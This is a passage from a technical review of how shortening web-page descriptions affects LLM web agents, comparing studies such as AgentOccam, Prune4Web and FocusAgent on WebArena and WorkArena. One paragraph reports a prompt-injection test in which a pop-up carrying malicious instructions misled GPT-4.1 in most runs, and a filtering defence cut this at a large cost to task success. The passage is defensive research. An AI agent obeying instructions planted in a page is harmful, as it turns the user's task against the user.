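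A web agent could use such a report to scroll, go back or make a new plan. Aghzal and colleagues found that one round of replanning after a failure substantially improved success. On the CarMax site, a report that the page had no search box would have left the agent free to try the "Shop" link.

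## Shortening the page before the agent reads it

Developers can also shorten the page description, which researchers call observation reduction. A shorter description has fewer elements for the agent to mix up and takes less time to process. But if the software removes the element the agent needs, the agent can name it only by luck or by remembering it from an earlier page.

### One page, shortened three ways

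Suppose the agent has to order two standard laptops, and the laptop page also has a menu link and a help link. The correct next action is to type "2" into the quantity box, `a193`. This table shows what three kinds of software might keep:

| Line | Accessibility tree | Fixed rules | Ranking, top three | Selection by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `[a180] link 'My orders'` | Kept | Kept | Removed |
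| 2 | `[a191] heading 'Standard laptop'` | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 3 | `[a193] textbox 'Quantity' value='1'` | Kept | Removed | Kept |
| 4 | `[a195] button 'Add to cart'` | Kept | Removed | Kept |
| 5 | `[a196] button 'Order now'` | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 6 | `[a210] link 'Help'` | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| 7 | `[a211] StaticText 'Help'` | Removed | Removed | Removed |

Fixed rules are the same for every task. The rule here deletes text that only repeats a link's label. The ranking counts the words each line shares with the task of ordering two laptops, so it keeps "My orders" and drops the quantity box. Many ranking systems also keep the elements around each match, which would keep the box here. A language model can work out that this task involves a quantity, but it has to read the whole page first.

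### Fixed rules

An accessibility tree is already a version of the page shortened by fixed rules. In *AgentOccam*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) added rules that shortened it further by merging duplicate labels and rewriting tables and lists in Markdown, a simple text format. They tested each change to their agent on 190 tasks from WebArena, which has working copies of a shop, a forum and similar sites. These extra rules raised the success rate from 30.0% to 34.7% with GPT-4-Turbo and from 24.2% to 30.0% with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The gains were nine and eleven tasks, and neither exceeds two standard errors. On GitLab, a site for software projects, GPT-4-Turbo completed fewer tasks with the extra rules (9 of 41) than without them (15 of 41).

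The full set of changes raised GPT-4-Turbo's success rate on these tasks by 30.0 points, but the page rules account for only 4.7 of them. In another change, Yang and colleagues removed the scroll action and showed the agent the whole page at once, which lengthened the average page description from about 1,700 to 3,600 tokens. Success rose from 25.8% to 30.0%, again within the noise, so there is no sign that the extra text hurt.

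Fixed rules can also make HTML fit into a model's context window. In *Beyond Pixels* (2025), 42% of the raw pages exceeded GPT-4o's 128,000-token limit, and all of them fit after a program simplified the DOM. With the simplified DOM, the agent's success rate was 5.8 points higher than with labelled screenshots, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −13.6 to +26.0 points.

### Ranking elements by keywords

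The system that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prune4Web*, describe first plans the next step from a screenshot, without reading the HTML. A model then writes keywords for that step and gives each a weight, and an ordinary program scores every element *e*:

score(*e*) = Σ *w*ₖ · α(*k*, *a*) · β(*a*), summed over all keywords *k* and all attributes *a* of the element

Here *w*ₖ is the keyword's weight, α is higher for an exact match than for a partial one, and β is higher for visible text than for hidden attributes such as class names. The program passes the 20 highest-scoring elements to a model that chooses one.

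Suppose the planned step on the laptop page is to press "Order now", and the keywords are "order now" with a weight of 40 and "order" with a weight of 10. With α = 1 for an exact match, α = 0.6 for a matching word and β = 1 for visible text, the "Order now" button scores 40 + 6 = 46 and the "My orders" link scores 6. If the planned step is to enter a quantity, the keywords change and the text box should rank first. Choosing keywords from the planned step avoids the problem in the table above if the plan is right.

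To test the shortening separately from the planning, Zhang and colleagues gave their models the correct next step in words. A small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which they had trained for the task, had to find the element on saved pages from Mind2Web:

| Input | Right element still on the list (%) | Right element chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original HTML | – | 46.80 |
| 20 elements chosen by Prune4Web | 97.46 | 88.28 |
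| 20 elements, always including the right one | 100 | 90.28 |

This is the best evidence that shortening a page can reduce grounding errors. The gain was over 41 points, and only about two points were lost because the shortening deleted the target element. But the shortening also removed elements that a user can't operate and attached their text to nearby controls, so the list was better organized as well as shorter. The test doesn't include a stronger model reading the original HTML, so it can't show whether shortening would help such a model too.

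The 88.28% also depends on the model being given a correct plan. When the same kind of trained models had to plan each step themselves, they chose the right element only 42% to 46% of the time. In a small test on live websites, Prune4Web raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 26.3% to 31.6% and left GPT-4o's at 42.1%. The paper describes 30 tasks, but all these percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 19. If there were 19 tasks, GPT-4o-mini completed one more with Prune4Web than without it.

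### Selection by a language model

In Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues' *FocusAgent* (2025), software numbers the lines of the accessibility tree and a smaller language model lists the ranges to keep. The software deletes the rest and leaves a note of how many lines it removed. This typically cut the tree by 50% to 60%. These are the agents' success rates in percent:

| Agent's model | Tasks | Full tree | GPT-4.1-mini selects | GPT-5-mini selects |
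|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | WorkArena L1 | 53.6 | 51.5 | 53.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | WebArena | 36.5 | 32.3 | 39.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | WorkArena L1 | 56.7 | 52.7 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | WebArena | 44.6 | 39.9 | – |
| Qwen3-235B | WorkArena L1 | 27.0 | 33.9 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | WebArena | 22.0 | 22.0 | 21.8 |

Only Qwen3-235B's gain of 11.2 points on WorkArena clearly exceeds the noise. It supports the idea that shorter pages help weaker models, but the same model gained nothing on WebArena. The selecting model's choice of lines may also have hinted at how to do the task. That model, GPT-4.1-mini, completed 47.9% of the WorkArena tasks when it ran as the agent, far more than Qwen3-235B. When the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B selected the lines, Qwen3-235B still reached 34.2%, a gain of about two standard errors.

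The agent's success depends heavily on what the software removes. When Kerboua and colleagues simply cut each tree off after 5,000 tokens, GPT-4.1's success rate on WorkArena fell from 53.6% to 44.5%. In another test, GPT-4.1 completed 53.6% of the tasks when they deleted the text of irrelevant lines but kept the ids, and 51.5% when they removed those lines completely. This difference is small enough to be luck, but there is no sign in it that the extra ids confused the model.

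Kerboua and colleagues also looked at the tasks that an agent completed with the full tree but failed with the shortened one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 18 such tasks on WorkArena. Its total fell by 13, so it must have completed five other tasks only with the shortened tree. In four of the 18, Claude had to find the highest or lowest value in a set of charts. With the full tree, it read the answer off the page in one step. With the shortened tree, it spent all fifteen steps looking on other pages, because the selector had removed the values, which were in the charts' text descriptions.

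In another failed task, the agent had to configure an iPad mini before ordering it. The selector kept the product but removed the "Preview" button that reveals the color and storage options, and the agent scrolled up and down until it ran out of steps. A count of not-found errors would miss these failures because the agent kept taking valid actions. Deleting a target can also lead a model to invent one. When Aghzal and colleagues removed the action that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had chosen, the model made one up in 38% of cases.

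Shortening can also protect an agent from malicious instructions hidden in a page. On WebArena's forum tasks, a pop-up with such instructions misled GPT-4.1 in 90.4% of runs. A version of FocusAgent that warned the selector about attacks reduced this to 1.0%. But the agent completed only 2.0% of the tasks, compared with 51.8% when there was no attack. The selector had removed the button for closing the pop-up because the button contained the malicious text, so the pop-up stayed open and blocked the agent's clicks.

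### How many elements to keep

Shlomov, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *From Grounding to Planning*, measured the effect of the number of elements more directly. They gave GPT-4o a screenshot with numbered boxes, a list of candidate elements and an overall task from Mind2Web, and checked whether it chose the same next element as the person who had recorded the task. In one version, they made sure that the right element was always on the list:

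| Candidates | Right element chosen, always on the list (%) | Right element chosen, list from their best ranker (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.1 | – |
| 5 | 75.3 | – |
| 10 | 70.4 | 43.7 |
| 20 | 63.7 | 47.9 |
| 30 | 62.3 | 49.1 |
| 50 | 57.8 | 48.7 |
| All | 47.4 | 47.4 |

More candidates clearly made the choice harder, but part of the drop comes from the scoring. A longer list contains more reasonable alternatives to the recorded action, and choosing one of them counts as an error.

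The drop also provides little evidence about the ability to locate a named element, because Shlomov and colleagues used only the 703 actions for which their agent had found the right element when given the element's name. The longer lists therefore mainly made it harder to decide what to do next.

The last column shows the cost of deleting targets. If *r* is the probability that the right element survives and *a* is the probability that the model then chooses it, the overall accuracy is

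accuracy = *r* · *a*

A simpler ranker that used only similarity of meaning had an *r* of 74% with 50 candidates. The formula then predicts an accuracy of 0.74 × 57.8% = 43%, and the measured accuracy was 43.1%. Even the best ranker improved accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points over the full list, or about 12 of the 703 actions.

Shortening helps only if *r* is greater than the accuracy with the full page divided by the accuracy with a short list that includes the target. For GPT-4o with 50 candidates, that threshold is 47.4/57.8 = 82%. For the small model in the Prune4Web test, it is 46.8/90.3 = 52%, so shortening would have helped even if it had deleted nearly half of the targets. The two tests differ in other ways, but the threshold is generally lower for a model that does badly with the full page, because it would often have missed the deleted targets anyway.

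The risk of deleting an element the agent needs also grows over a run. If the software keeps the right element 97.5% of the time at each step, and the steps are independent, it has a 78% chance of keeping the right element in all ten steps of a run. A good agent may recover from a deletion by scrolling or taking another route.

### Minimal failure sets

Testing a reduction method on full tasks is slow. In *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, Enomoto and colleagues needed 232 hours to test 11 methods in 32 configurations on 33 WorkArena tasks with one model. So they looked for a quicker measure, based on which parts of a page an agent needs.

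They split each page *H* into small pieces, such as one element's text, its tag or one of its attributes. For any set of pieces *X*, f(*X*) = 1 if removing *X* at one step of a successful run makes the task fail, and f(*X*) = 0 otherwise. The minimal failure set is the smallest set whose removal causes failure:

*X*\* = arg min |*X*|, over all *X* ⊆ *H* with f(*X*) = 1

A reduction method *R* turns the page *H* into a shorter page *R*(*H*). Its coverage is the share of test pages on which it keeps the entire set:

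coverage(*R*) = (number of pages in *D* with *X*\* ⊆ *R*(*H*)) / |*D*|

*D* is the collection of test pages, each with its own set. Keeping the full page gives a coverage of 1, so the researchers compare methods that keep similar amounts of text.

Trying every combination of pieces would take far too long, so they built approximate sets in four stages:

1. They collected 63 successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1, and sampled 321 steps.
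2. At each step, the agent had listed the pieces of the page that it considered relevant to its action. The researchers removed all of them and let the agent continue to the end of the task.
3. If the agent failed twice, they kept the step. This left 81 steps with an average of about seven pieces each.
4. They restored groups of pieces and checked whether the agent still chose the same wrong action. They repeated this with smaller groups until they could restore nothing more without changing the action.

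This produced 59 sets, 80% of which held a single piece, so one missing attribute or piece of text can be enough to make a run fail. But at about three quarters of the sampled steps, removing everything the agent had listed did not make it fail twice, so pages often contain other clues or routes to the goal.

Some of the sets may be due to chance. If an agent failed 30% of the time even with the full page, it would fail twice in a row at 9% of steps, or about 29 of the 321. These cases would tend to become single-piece sets, because the search stops when one piece is left.

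Coverage is also too strict for the larger sets. On the laptop page, the HTML identifies the quantity box through the label text "Quantity" and the attribute `id="qty"`. If the agent fails only when both clues are missing, the minimal failure set contains both. A method that deletes only one does no harm, but it counts as a miss because coverage requires keeping the whole set. This affects at most the 20% of sets with more than one piece.

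Despite these problems, coverage predicts success well. Across the 32 configurations, the rank correlation between coverage and success was 0.889 on WorkArena, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was 0.875 after the researchers allowed for how much of the page each method kept. When they measured coverage on some task types and success on others, the correlation averaged 0.838. Calculating coverage for all the configurations took 48 minutes.

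A repeat of the study on WebLinx, a collection of recorded browsing sessions in which a model predicts one action at a time, found a correlation of 0.707. Visible text appeared in 59.5% of the WebLinx sets of important pieces, about twice the share on WorkArena, where tags and attributes mattered more. A rule that works well on one site may therefore delete parts of the page that the agent needs on another.

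### Speed and success on full tasks

Enomoto and colleagues used coverage to develop better fixed rules. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite a pruning program, favoring versions that kept more of the minimal failure sets while reducing pages to a fifth of their length. The training sets came from the same 33 task types with different details, so the program is tailored to WorkArena.

These are the results with Qwen3.5-122B as the agent. The success rates for the methods other than full HTML and the optimized program are calculated from the differences that the researchers report:

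| Method | Share of HTML kept (%) | Tasks completed (%) | Time to shorten one page (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HTML | 100 | 48.5 | 0 |
| Only elements in the accessibility tree | 50 | 36.4 | 0.3 |
| Optimized program | 18 | 40.9 | 0.1 |
| Ranking by shared words | 24 | 12.1 | 0.1 |
| Ranking by similarity of meaning | 26 | 28.8 | 3.0 |
| The same, with a query written by a language model | 20 | 28.8 | 13.8 |
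| Prune4Web | 10 | 24.2 | 28.3 |
| FocusAgent | 22 | 31.8 | 105.7 |

The optimized program cut the total time per step from 65.7 to 30.2 seconds. Nearly all the time saved came from the agent's model, which took 11.7 seconds per step instead of 47.3. The agent succeeded in 27 of 66 runs instead of 32, or 84% of the original success rate. The 95% confidence interval for the change in success rate runs from a loss of 22.7 percentage points to a gain of 6.1, so the true loss could be much larger or zero.

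On WebLinx, a similar program cut the time from 30.0 to 9.7 seconds. The share of correct actions fell from 14.4% to 12.7%, a small but statistically significant loss.

The table is a harsh test of FocusAgent because Enomoto and colleagues had Qwen3.5-397B read the full HTML, while Kerboua and colleagues' own study had a much smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, select lines from accessibility trees. In that study, the selection added 7.6 seconds to a 2.5-second step, but total costs fell by 19% because the agent's more expensive model had less to read.

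Ranking by shared words did worst, for the same reason it lost the quantity box on the laptop page. In one WorkArena task, the agent had to set a user's date format to "dd/MM/yyyy". The task description shared no words with that menu option, so the ranking missed it even when it kept 500 elements. The optimized program kept the option because one of its rules preserves all menus and their options.

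### Whether newer open models still gain from shorter pages

None of the shortened versions beat full HTML, which had the highest success rate of all 32 configurations when Enomoto and colleagues averaged the results of Qwen3.5-122B and MiniMax-M2.5, another open model. They plot MiniMax-M2.5's separate results without listing the numbers, and describe its trends as consistent with Qwen's.

This differs from their April 2026 comparison, in which most open models did worse with HTML than with accessibility trees. Newer open models may handle long pages better. But shortened HTML differs from an accessibility tree even when it keeps only the elements that appear in the tree; for instance, the tree can give a control a readable name that its HTML element lacks. Qwen3.5-122B might have done better with the tree than with full HTML, but the study did not test this.

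Some evidence suggests that new open models do well with accessibility trees. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen 3.6-27B on WorkArena L1 using trees with repeated text removed. It completed 55.6% of the tasks, compared with 48.5% for the larger Qwen3.5-122B with full HTML. This is only a hint, because the models, software and task versions also differ. When they tested the removal of repeated text separately, it saved tokens but had mixed effects on success.

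### Choosing a page length

Few of these studies measured grounding errors. The Prune4Web and *From Grounding to Planning* tests compared the chosen element with a recorded one, but did not separate invented elements from wrong ones. *AgentOccam*, *FocusAgent*, *Beyond Pixels* and the study by Hajimiri and colleagues measured success on whole tasks. The second study by Enomoto and colleagues measured whole-task success on WorkArena and scored single actions on WebLinx. None of them counted not-found errors before and after shortening, so they don't show whether shorter pages make agents invent fewer elements.

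After the April comparison, Enomoto and colleagues recommended choosing the page description according to the model's capability and thinking budget. Kerboua and colleagues accept their finding but argue that shortening remains useful for weaker models, for lower costs and for security. The Prune4Web test supports shortening for very small models. For larger ones, labels such as "open" or "weaker" don't reliably predict whether shortening helps. Qwen3-235B gained from shorter trees on WorkArena but not on WebArena, and the newer Qwen3.5-122B did best with the longest pages.

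A developer should therefore compare page descriptions on the model and websites the agent will use, and check how often the shortened page still contains the element the agent needs. Fixed rules that remove only repeated text are the safest start, because they keep every control on the page. Stronger shortening makes more sense when speed or cost matters more than a few points of success rate.

An agent could also start with a short page and request the full one only when it can't find its target. At the average page lengths in the April comparison, this would use fewer tokens than always sending HTML if the agent requested the full page at fewer than 88% of steps. None of these studies tested such a system. It would work only if the agent detected that its target was missing, and in the tests with impossible requests, even GPT-5 often clicked something anyway.
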